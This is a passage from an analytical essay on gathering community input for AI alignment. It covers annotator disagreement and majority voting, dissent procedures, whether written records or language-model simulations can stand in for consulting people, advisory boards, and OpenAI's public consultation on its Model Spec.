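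Maurer and colleagues also found reason to be cautious about small samples. When they randomly split one large pool of annotators into two demographically similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to find posts full of slang and misspellings less hateful. The researchers traced this to more Hindu annotators having received such posts by chance. A developer that didn't check might have reported it as a Hindu attitude.

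### What majority voting does to the minority

Once a developer has collected divided answers, it has to decide what to train on. Suppose 60% of a community finds an expression harmless and 40% finds it hateful, and the developer labels it by majority vote among $n$ randomly chosen members, where $n$ is odd. The chance that the label follows the 60% is

$$P(n)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,n-k}$$

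Suppose 60% of a community holds one view, 40% holds the opposite view, and each label is decided by a majority vote among randomly chosen annotators. With three annotators, the majority's view wins if all three hold it (a 21.6% chance) or exactly two do (43.2%), for a total of about 65%. The chance rises to 79% with 15 annotators and 98% with 101. Over 100 such questions, the minority's view would decide about 35 labels with three annotators but only about two with 101. Hiring more annotators usually improves data, but here it reduces the number of labels that reflect the minority's view.

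How unfair this is depends on whether the same people lose each time. If the dissenters change from question to question, everyone gets their way on roughly 60 of the 100 questions. If they are always the same people, such as older gay men who remember the word as a threat, those people get their way on about two.

A developer can instead keep the proportion of annotators on each side. Adding annotators then helps the minority, because the margin of error on its share falls from about 55 percentage points with three people to about 10 with 101. The reward model's scores can reflect the split, but a model that always gives the higher-scoring answer will still give the one the 60% preferred. For the disagreement to affect what users see, the developer would need to take another step, such as having the model ask about context or mention that people object to the word.

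Majority voting also encourages developers to see dissenters as bad workers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces this partly to two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced, and may belong to the group under discussion and understand the post better than the others do. Fleisig and colleagues also note that most researchers who keep disagreement in their training data still test their models against majority labels, so a model that had learned a minority's view would score lower.

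Some annotators are careless, and they are hard to tell apart from dissenters. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters for the 350 conversations and dropped 19 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These are sensible signs of inattention, but a very strict person might sincerely consider all 350 conversations unsafe. Fleisig and colleagues recommend the safer check of including a few items on which no reasonable person could disagree and removing only people who get those wrong.

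### Does keeping disagreement make a better model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how these choices affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each use five-point scales to rate five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, and about three people rated each one. Raters gave different scores to the same answer about 85% of the time.

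The researchers then built five versions of the toxicity ratings, trained seven small and medium-sized models on each, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
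| One rater's answer only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives improves safety.

However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average hides disagreement as thoroughly as a majority vote does (ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3). The benefit may therefore come mostly from using everyone's scores, including how strongly they felt, rather than from preserving the split between them. Requiring full agreement may have done so badly because it leaves only about 15% of the answers.

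The study also measured toxicity, not whether dissenters preferred the resulting model. A model can become less toxic in ways that please only the majority. Both countries are Western, conservatives and older people were underrepresented, and the researchers pooled everyone's ratings instead of studying disagreement inside one community. Their results are a good reason to keep minority ratings, but they don't show that keeping them gives a minority any influence.

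### Members whom leaders would rather not hear

Sometimes a group's leaders have a motive to leave particular members out. In *The Boundaries of Blackness*, the political scientist Cathy Cohen drew on interviews with activists, ministers, officials and people with AIDS to study how African Americans responded to the epidemic. Cohen found that AIDS divided the community. She used the term "secondary marginalisation" to describe how a group that suffers discrimination can push its own most stigmatised members to the margins, in this case gay men and people who injected drugs.

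Political Science Now's *A Roundtable on Cathy Cohen's Boundaries of Blackness at 20* connects this to respectability politics, in which a marginalised group's elites blame members' troubles on personal failings instead of structural inequality. The advocacy groups Strolovitch studied neglected their worse-off members, perhaps without meaning to, but leaders who practise respectability politics have a reason to keep some members quiet, because they fear those members will embarrass the rest.

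Suppose a developer asks a council of Black ministers how its model should discuss sexual health, and they say the model should never connect Black users with HIV. The rule would protect people from an insulting assumption. It could also stop the model from giving a Black gay man useful advice about his risk, and he would probably have had no part in the council's decision.

Consulting a gay organisation as well might not help him. Cohen's essay *Punks, Bulldaggers, and Welfare Queens* opens with the resignation of three Black members from the board of Gay Men's Health Crisis, the largest and oldest AIDS organisation in the United States, over what they saw as their subservient position. A developer could consult one Black organisation and one gay organisation and think it had covered everybody, without hearing from anyone who was both Black and gay.

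### When dissenters cannot leave

Political theorists call members who disagree with their group minorities within minorities, and differ over what outsiders owe them. The debate grew partly out of Susan Moller Okin's question of whether multiculturalism is bad for women. Okin argued that a state that gives a cultural group special rights may strengthen the men who run the group. Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, describes how liberals divide. Some would leave a group alone as long as it behaves peacefully towards others. Chandran Kukathas adds that the group must let dissenters leave. Will Kymlicka goes further and asks the group to respect basic liberties and sexual equality among its members.

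Kukathas's position is attractively simple. If a woman stays in a strict religious community that she is free to leave, outsiders can infer that she values it more than she dislikes its rules, and they don't have to judge her religion for her. The position also avoids giving a state or technology company an excuse to reform a group it has long mistreated.

Staying in a group doesn't show that a member accepts how it treats them if leaving is too hard. Leslie Green, who wrote about the rights of "internal minorities", pointed out that leaving a religion or culture is nothing like leaving a club, because people may lose their family, their home and their sense of who they are. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by two expelled Hutterites for a share of their colony's communal property. Someone who expects to leave with nothing may stay despite objecting to how the group treats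 them. Ben-Porath observes that liberal theorists pair the right to leave with a duty on the wider society to make leaving possible.

Leaving is even less of a remedy when a group's answers are used as alignment data. A woman who dislikes a Muslim panel's advice can resign from the panel, and she may be able to leave her faith, at some personal sacrifice. But a model that has learned to give religious answers to people with names like hers will still give them to her, because she never joined that category and can't resign from it. A developer can therefore infer very little about whether she accepts the advice from her decision to stay on the panel or keep using the model. The case for letting a group settle matters internally is weaker here than in Kukathas's account, and a developer that relies on the group's answer has more reason to find out who opposed it.

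### Procedures for dissent

A panel can record disagreement by publishing the vote count and exact wording for each question. "Fifty-eight of 97 Sikh respondents preferred this answer" is much more informative than "Sikhs preferred this answer", and reporting it takes almost no extra work. A count shows how many people disagreed but not why, and it includes only the people the developer reached. It can also expose dissenters on a small panel. If a village knows who its three panellists are, a two-to-one vote on homosexuality could put the dissenter in danger, so such a panel should vote in secret and combine its totals with those of other panels.

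Dissenters could write minority reports explaining their reasons, as judges do when they disagree with a court's ruling. These reports would also reveal disagreements that a vote conceals. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular value, with 49% asking for it, but some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views included. A panel could vote unanimously for "truthful answers about our faith" and still disagree in the same way about what "truthful" means. A developer can ignore a minority report, but requiring a published reply would at least make the developer give a reason. Dissenters who face danger could leave their reports unsigned.

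Okin wanted women to take part in negotiations over a group's rights, especially young women, because older women had often come to support the existing rules. A developer could convene a separate panel of young Muslim women, without elders present. It would need a way to choose which subgroups get a panel, since any group can be divided into ever smaller ones and each panel will have dissenters. A group association index well below 1 is one sign that a group's members hold different views, though a developer that tests dozens of subgroups will find a few such values by chance. A better reason for a separate panel is that a rule would affect some members differently, as the rule about HIV would affect Black gay men.

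Chance and colleagues let participants leave their study at any time, and people who have shared painful experiences should have that right. But withdrawing their answers protects their privacy, not their influence. If 40 of 100 panellists object to a rule and ten of the objectors withdraw their answers, recorded opposition falls from 40% to 33%, and the community looks more united because objectors left. Deleting the answers also doesn't remove what a finished model has learned from them, so the developer would have to retrain the model to remove it. A partial remedy is to let people withdraw their answers but leave an anonymous record that they objected.

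Before asking anything, a developer could commit to a standard for saying that a community holds a view, and report no position when the standard isn't met. It might require that the 95% confidence interval for the share in favour lie entirely above two-thirds, and that no subgroup with a special stake be mostly opposed. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos find that 20 annotators per comment are usually enough to link polarisation to groups, but this standard would often need more. If 16 of 20 randomly chosen members agree, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so its lower end is below two-thirds. If 80 of 100 agree, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%, which meets the first requirement.

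Two-thirds is an arbitrary threshold, and a developer might prefer another, but it matters more that the developer chooses it before seeing the answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* instead set its cut-off to produce a constitution of the desired length. When the community has no position, the model must still say something, so the developer has to make the decision itself and say so. It might also use division as an excuse to ignore objections. If 65% of a community objects to a slur, the rule doesn't let the developer report a community view, but the objection is still strong evidence that the word hurts many people.

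### When a group needs one voice

All of these procedures except withdrawal make a group's disagreements more visible, which can weaken a group that already has little power. The Montgomery bus boycott succeeded partly because the city could not divide the participants, though the mayor tried. If the boycott's leaders had published a vote in which 30% of riders favoured a compromise, the mayor would surely have quoted it. A developer that doesn't want to change its model could similarly cite the one autistic adviser who likes it as it is.

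It is also somewhat presumptuous for a company to tell a community how to treat its dissenters. If a developer refused to listen to a Cree council until the council set up panels for women and young people, it would be interfering in the nation's government, as outsiders have done too often already.

These are good reasons to let a group bargain as one, but they don't require all its members to think alike. A union can choose a demand by secret ballot and present it as its own, and members who voted against it can still support a strike. Dissenters lose much less if they took part in the ballot and can reopen the question later. The people Cohen describes had usually lost before any such vote, because leaders had decided that the problems these people faced were not the group's.

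What a developer may fairly ask depends on how it will use the answer. If it is negotiating terms with a council, such as who may use recordings of a ceremony, it can accept the council's position without asking how members voted. If it wants to know what members find insulting, it needs the range of their opinions, because a position agreed for the sake of unity will mislead it. It can collect those opinions confidentially, share the results with the community's representatives first and let them argue over what to publish. It should also keep a private channel open for members who would be in trouble at home if anyone knew they had used it.

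## Whether records or simulations can replace asking people

Members who risk punishment, such as expulsion from a congregation, for answering a developer's questions are safest if the developer never asks them. The developer might instead study the community's written rules, the posts it leaves up on a forum, or the replies of a language model told to answer as a member. These substitutes usually cost less than a panel.

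Suppose a program could predict perfectly how every Sikh would answer a question about turbans at work. In Coyne's terms, it would supply perfect evidence, and the developer would have no further reason to ask Sikhs if representing them only means knowing what they would say. But if speaking for people requires their authorisation, a prediction can't supply it, however accurate it is. Even a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office, because people still have to vote, and until they do they can change their minds, stay at home or demand a different candidate.

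### Rules and guides a community has written

Many online communities keep rules and wikis that tell newcomers how to behave. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, propose that researchers start from these documents. They mean communities with a shared identity and norms, such as Wikipedia's editors, and not everyone who happens to use ChatGPT. In a "collaborative testbed", members help build and test a model in the place where people will use it. Zent and colleagues make three recommendations:

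1. Treat the community's documents as a legitimate proxy for consultation. A team building a model to judge arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, could begin with the forum's long guide to arguing well.
2. Use the community's own discussions as feedback. Volunteers who rate obstacles on pavements might disagree about an uneven surface because they have different mobility devices in mind. After discussing it, the researchers could have the model give a separate rating for each device.
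3. Let what members learn flow back into their documents. People's idea of a good answer changes as they judge a model's output, so they revise their guide and the researchers revise the model to match. Zent and colleagues call this a "collective meaning cascade", a term they take from earlier work on Wikipedia.

Zent and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, so they explain the proposal without testing it. But unlike other substitutes, written rules give a community a way to refuse research. r/changemyview and r/AskHistorians have published guidelines on what researchers may do, and some other forums ban surveys. Zent and colleagues asked r/changemyview's moderators to review their plans before using the forum in their examples.

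A document is a poor guide to questions its writers weren't considering. The moderators of an epilepsy forum might ban talk of doses because they can't check the advice. Members might still want a model to explain their prescriptions, and a developer that copied the ban would give them less help than they wanted. Zent and colleagues accept that these documents often won't cover what a researcher needs, and that not all of them came from a democratic process. They recommend starting with the documents to avoid wasting members' time, and their other two recommendations need members to take part. Even then, organisers and frequent posters may dominate, and people who only read the forum may go unheard.

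### Posts a community lets stand

Most communities have written nothing about AI, and asking their members can do harm. People with eating disorders, for example, might find it distressing to compare a model's bad answers. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to infer a community's preferences from the replies it already accepts. Their method (DGRO) works as follows:

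1. Collect posts and the replies that the community accepted, going by signs such as upvotes, further replies or survival of moderation.
2. Convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. For a new post, find the most similar old posts (150 in the main tests) and take the replies to them.
4. Score each candidate reply by how densely the old replies cluster around it.
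5. Pair the candidates, and record the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.
6. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, as though people had made the choices.

For a candidate reply with embedding $x$, the score is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $B$ is the set of similar old posts, $x_j$ is the embedding of the reply to post $j$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly an old reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and there are three old replies. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them scores about 0.70. A candidate at distances of 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.09, so the method records the first as preferred.

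Gerard and Volkova checked the scores on seven Reddit forums where votes showed which of two replies people preferred. The preferred reply scored higher in 57% to 72% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained on human preferences identified the preferred reply in 65% to 80% of pairs. The scores were nearly as accurate as the reward model on r/AskHistorians (72% against 74%) but not on a cooking forum (57% against 72%). They were generally more accurate where voters agreed more strongly.

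The pool of old replies in this check included both more and less popular ones, so the score measured how typical a reply was. Typical replies are often popular, but scoring replies this way is a bad way to find out what a minority thinks. If one member in 20 writes that some common advice made their illness worse, few replies in the pool will resemble theirs, and the method will tend to record their reply as the worse answer.

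Gerard and Volkova then trained models for three sets of eating disorder communities and one Russian-language community that documents a conflict. Three language models compared the answers for relevance and authenticity, and on a sample of 200 examples they agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. DGRO's answers beat those of an off-the-shelf model 72% to 81% of the time, but those of a model trained in the ordinary way on the same community's text only 54% to 58% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the community's posts, with the inferred preferences adding a little.

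The method always ranks one candidate reply higher, even if neither is any good. In one eating disorder community, someone had defended buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide from pharmacies that mix their own. Both candidate replies were unsuitable, and the method ranked a definition of the keto diet higher.

DGRO can postpone asking people but can't replace it, by its designers' own account. Gerard and Volkova warn that it learns the "revealed preferences of those who remain" and may encode the values of whoever holds power in the community. Suppose a forum's moderators delete complaints about a harmful diet, and the people who complained leave. The remaining posts will look like agreement, and a model trained on them will recommend the diet. A group of coordinated voters could produce the same effect on purpose. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent,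 and that developers should consult the people affected before using the method in sensitive communities.

### Language models that answer as members

A developer could skip the community's records and tell a language model to answer as a blind person or a Black woman. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares such answers with those of people who have the identity and those of outsiders who imagine having it. The study covered 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4, and had 3,200 human participants.

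When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models often sounded more like the outsiders than like members. Wang and colleagues applied six measures of similarity to each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Online text rarely comes with information about who wrote it, and much of the text that mentions blind people comes from sighted authors, so the models may have learned what sighted people imagine blindness is like.

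The models also flattened groups by giving too narrow a range of answers. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only about three of the five possible positions. More randomness didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to produce gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though differences remained.

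Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal on tasks closer to annotation, such as explaining whether a post was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers, and they consider replacement more acceptable there. But they ran the models in mid-2023, so it matters more whether newer ones do better.

### Where simulations have improved

Newer models can reproduce a population's overall answers quite well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on an American survey of attitudes and a 63-country survey of values. When they asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, most of the models came close to the real American distribution. In consumer research, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that reproduced how people ranked personal-care products in 57 surveys, at about 90% of the reliability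 people show when they answer twice.

Models do worse at showing how groups differ. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. Chen and colleagues call the result a caricature, and larger models were no better. This fits with the narrow range of answers that Wang and colleagues found. The share of variation that group membership explains is

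$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups}+\text{variation within groups}}$$

Suppose the variation is 1 between groups and 9 within them, so group membership explains 10% of the total. A model that gets every group's average right but cuts the variation within groups to 1 raises that share to 50%. Chen and colleagues found that the models also exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

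*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports the opposite fault. Replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and race had the weakest effect. The two studies used different surveys and methods, so they may both be right. But a developer can't tell which fault its own simulation has without comparing it to real answers, which requires asking people.

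The most favourable results come from simulations of particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, updated November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI interviewer to speak with 1,052 American adults for two hours each. They then had models predict how each person had answered a survey.

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy |
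|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Further training on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own consistency after two weeks | 79.5% |

The best simulation came within about five points of matching people's answers as well as they matched their own when asked again. On eight kinds of distortion, such as too little variety, it also closed most of the gap between a demographic simulation and real people. But each improvement came from learning more from real people, so these simulations extend what people said to further questions. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found that personas built from unrelated behavioural data rarely did better than simple demographic details, mainly because the data came from a different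 population.

A community that is hard to survey will probably be hard to simulate. A simulator can also be accurate for a whole sample but inaccurate for a group within it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a simulator tuned on a small pilot survey. On one measure of agreement with real answers, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 for all 1,392 respondents but 0.40 for the 215 conservatives.

### What people lose when a model answers for them

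Would a simulation that matched every member be good enough? In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants, including three commercial products. Supporters wanted to save time and money, make data more diverse and spare people from harm. Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously and accept that better models may overcome practical faults such as invented facts and outdated attitudes.

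Agnew and colleagues argue that other problems would remain however good the models became. People who take part in a project can withhold their data, complain, resist or drop out. If the project is unethical, they can tell a regulator or a journalist, which a simulated participant won't do. Replacing people with simulations gives their power to the developer. Agnew and colleagues find it especially troubling to do this to marginalised people in the name of diversity, since their exclusion was the original problem.

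Researchers who replace participants with language models also lose a way to understand the answers. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that appears in a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, which registers a preference for one of two websites. The researcher cannot tell whether the alien preferred anything. With a human participant, the researcher can imagine being in that person's place and work out what a click probably meant. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but a fluent answer can make a researcher forget that they still differ from people.

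Even anonymous annotators have some power to lose when a simulation replaces them. They can refuse a task or talk to the press, and those who find one another can organise. The argument about power is much stronger, though, when a simulation replaces a panel that could negotiate with the developer. Agnew and colleagues accept that a community might prefer not to take part, and suggest asking whether it does. Members could then set the aims of a simulation, monitor it and object when it misrepresents them.

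### Finding questions and checking coverage

Records and simulations are most useful before a developer consults people. A developer could search an epilepsy forum for complaints about chatbots, or have a model suggest situations in which advice about seizures might go wrong. The model doesn't need to imitate a group to do this. On three brainstorming tasks, Wang and colleagues tried personas with no stated race, gender, age or disability, such as someone who has a cat named George and likes chicken and rice. They found that these produced at least as much variety as personas that included those traits.

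A simulation can also reveal that a panel has missed someone. If simulated respondents keep mentioning driving licences and nobody on the epilepsy panel has lost one, the developer should look for people who have. But a lack of objections from simulated respondents shows very little. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real people's answers to 100 survey questions were from those of the most similar simulated person. They divided this by the distance between real people, so a score of 1 would mean the simulation covered real people as well as another human sample would.

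Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys, where lower is better. Drawing each answer at random from the real distribution for that question, without trying to make one person's answers fit together, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. Some stronger models and settings matched or beat these random draws, but none did as well as a statistical model that also captured how real answers go together. A simulation is most likely to miss people with unusual combinations of opinions, perhaps including a devout Muslim who supports gay marriage.

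People who want a sample that mirrors the population could accept a simulation as an estimate of opinion, as long as recent answers from real members had confirmed its accuracy for that group and type of question. But they would have to reject it as a replacement for a lottery, because nobody in the community would have a chance of being selected.

Those who favour chosen representatives would not let a developer treat any prediction as consent. A First Nation's published data policy could count as its position on the matters it covers, because its government issued the policy and can change it, but members who upvote a post are not giving permission for anything.

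People who prioritize direct experience would object most to a simulated account of what it is like to be blind, since it may be a sighted person's guess presented as testimony. They could accept a search of what blind people have written, though it would miss any harm that nobody has described.

Someone who denies that anyone speaks for Muslims could still let an individual Muslim authorise a simulation of themselves, check its answers and switch it off. But they would not let a developer prompt a model to answer as "a Muslim" and report the reply as what Muslims think.

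## How much weight the community's word carries

Finding the right people to speak for a community achieves little if the developer can ignore them. A developer could read a First Nation's data policy, or spend a year meeting with an elected council, and then train its model as planned.

Suppose a developer wants its model to retell Cree ceremonial stories. The developer could tell a Cree council what it has decided, ask for the council's opinion before deciding, promise a written reason for any advice it rejects, or agree to go ahead only if the council consents. The table shows what each arrangement requires.

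| Influence | What the developer must do | What the speakers need |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Announce its decision | Nothing, since they decide nothing |
| Consultation | Ask before deciding | Knowledge of the subject or of members' opinions |
| A reasoned answer | Explain publicly why it rejected an objection | A stake in the decision and an objection specific enough to answer |
| A veto | Stop if the community refuses | Authority from the community over that subject, which members can withdraw |

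The position paper *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025) proposes "Democracy Levels", a scale with milestones towards democratic AI. It treats *Collective Constitutional AI* and Meta's Community Forums as initial steps.

### Why a veto needs a stronger mandate

An unrepresentative adviser does more damage when given more power. Suppose an adviser misjudges what most members want on 30 of 100 questions. If the adviser has the final say, all 30 mistakes take effect. A developer that only consults the adviser can check with other members. If it catches 24 of the mistakes, six take effect.

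A veto also affects members who disagree with it. If the council blocks the ceremonial stories, a Cree teacher who wanted the model's help with a lesson loses that help. The teacher can complain to the council and vote against its members at the next election. But if the veto belonged to a scholar whom the developer had met through a friend, the teacher could do nothing about it.

Each additional veto also makes a clause in a model's constitution less likely to survive. If 15 groups can each block a clause, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting, the clause survives only about 21% of the time ($0.9^{15}$). Developers therefore have good reason to limit each veto to matters that mainly concern the group holding it. They also need a default for when a veto is used. A model can decline to retell a story, but if autistic organisations blocked both "autistic people" and "people with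 autism", it would still need a term for them.

Reserving vetoes for communities with strong institutions gives less power to people whose institutions a government destroyed, as does Weijer and Emanuel's scheme for group consent. A right to a reasoned answer partly makes up for this because it requires no mandate. The warehouse worker who lost a job after disclosing their epilepsy doesn't need to represent anyone to deserve a reply about the model's advice. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't answer each complaint separately, but it could group similar ones and publish a reply to each group.

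### What advisory boards in health research have achieved

Most community advisory boards can give advice but can't stop a study. Health researchers have used them for decades, yet there is little evidence on whether they are effective. Schmand et al. and Safo et al. report board members' accounts of researchers using the boards to recruit participants.

The lack of evidence doesn't mean the boards fail. A board may be most useful when it talks researchers out of a bad study, which leaves nothing to measure. AI developers could test a board's influence more easily by training one version of a model with the board's changes and one without, then asking community members to compare the answers without knowing which version gave them.

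A board might drift towards recruitment because a sponsor can count the 200 participants it brought in, but will find it harder to put a value on an objection that delayed the study by a month. Members who want to seem useful will notice which contribution the sponsor thanks them for. Kaminstein and Brown describe boards that went further and began to carry the institution's messages to the community. The headman in Ingwavuma who spoke of reminding residents to cooperate was doing something similar. The programme in Kilifi tried to avoid this by not asking its representatives to teach residents about research.

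An AI company's advisers could drift in the same way. A developer might invite an imam to criticise its model's answers about Islam, then ask him to tell his congregation that the model is safe. Explaining the project to people who trust him is useful, and he may believe what he tells them. But he will find it harder to criticise the model after vouching for it, so the developer should get its criticism from somebody else.

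### Paying people for their advice

Members of an unpaid board need to be able to afford to serve. Someone who earns $15 an hour would lose $720 a year in wages by attending a monthly meeting that takes four hours, including travel, and might also have to pay for childcare. A salaried professor may lose no pay. New Hampshire's poorly paid legislature attracted many older homemakers, and an unpaid panel on epilepsy would probably also attract people with free time and another source of income.

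Paying people to take part lets poorer people join, but it may also make them less independent if the money comes from the developer. A fee of $100 a meeting means little to a professor but may cover a cleaner's weekly groceries. The people who can join only because they are paid therefore have the most to lose by annoying the company that pays them.

A developer can reduce this pressure without going back to unpaid service. Many countries forbid the government to cut a judge's pay, so judges can rule against it without losing income. Similarly, a developer could give a fixed sum to an independent body at the start of a panel's term, and that body could pay every member the same whatever they say. Limiting members to one term would also remove any reason to please someone in the hope of being reappointed. The developer could still refuse to fund another panel, so a panel that funds itself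 or draws on public money would be more independent.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's public consultation on its Model Spec shows how much can happen between people's answers and a company's decision. OpenAI said at a public event that the team behind the consultation grew out of a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the document.

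The main exercise, which OpenAI published in August 2025, also had about 1,000 participants. About a third lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. They all had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. The process had five stages:

1. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt they ranked four answers and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions, and GPT-4o had written the fourth.
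2. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.
3. Where the two rankings differed, a researcher or another model proposed a change to the Spec.
4. OpenAI tested the proposals. It checked whether the automated ones brought the model's rankings closer to the participants', and had a model judge whether participants' written reasons supported the researcher's ones.
5. OpenAI's staff reviewed, rewrote, adopted, deferred or rejected the proposals.

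The participants were involved only in the first stage. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with them and may have misread what they wanted. In one conversation, a researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The automated method could handle far more people, but OpenAI worries that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate because people find those parts harder to interpret.

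The 80% agreement between participants and the model that applied the Spec is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. OpenAI had trained that model partly on human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like and not because the Spec required it. The figure is also an average across topics. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

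In the disagreements over political content, OpenAI adopted one change and refused another. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise, the adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the politician, party or campaign. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes that wording. It allows the model to write a speech for "Candidate X" but not posts that play on the economic anxieties of young British adults. Many participants had also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting.

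OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. A participant can judge one persuasive letter, but that letter tells them little about an election in which a campaign sends ten million, each written to exploit its reader's fears. Participants who ranked answers individually had no mandate to accept that risk for everyone else. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to them and asked again. It could have reached many of them, since 685 came back for a later study.

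*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used criteria that participants had written or rated during the original exercise, such as "give a factual reply only". The 685 returning participants and 297 new ones ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. A little over 60% of the time, they preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria. The researchers did not ask them about proposed changes to the Spec, and the paper reports none.

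*CoVal* also shows how a scoring rule can reduce the influence of participants' own words. If an answer met a criterion, the criterion added the following to the answer's score, before an adjustment that put all prompts on the same scale:

$$\text{average rating}\times n^{1/4}$$

$n$ is the number of people who rated the criterion. Participants rated ready-made criteria from OpenAI, but nobody else saw the criteria they wrote themselves, so $n$ was 1 for those. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average added 10, while one that a participant wrote and rated 5 added only 5. Trusting a criterion more when many people support it is reasonable, but participants never had a chance to support the criteria that others wrote.

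A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the participants' dominant views. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the answer to include Islamic context, and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version included neither request. The English requirement would have excluded most people in rural Senegal, so the people the prompt was about had little chance to say which they preferred.

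The other prominent proposal that OpenAI did not adopt was to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, but OpenAI deferred it to do more work on safeguards. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would soon get the feature (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The following March, OpenAI put it on indefinite hold. Staff, investors and advisors had pushed back against it, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products.

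The decision may have been right, since participants had ranked answers without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. But if the Financial Times' account is correct, survey participants had no power to start something that staff, advisers and investors could stop.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from across the company approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several prompts for revision, and the account describes no new round of consultation. OpenAI had also warned that it would be less likely to adopt the public's proposals for rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which users can't override. So the public has the least influence over the rules that constrain users most. OpenAI consulted participants and published reasons for some of its refusals, but participants had no veto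 and no right to an answer.

### The argument for binding decisions

Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, argues in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that citizens, not corporations, should decide what "aligned" means. The underlying idea is that decisions that affect the public need the public's authority, which a company can't supply through good intentions or by hiring experts.

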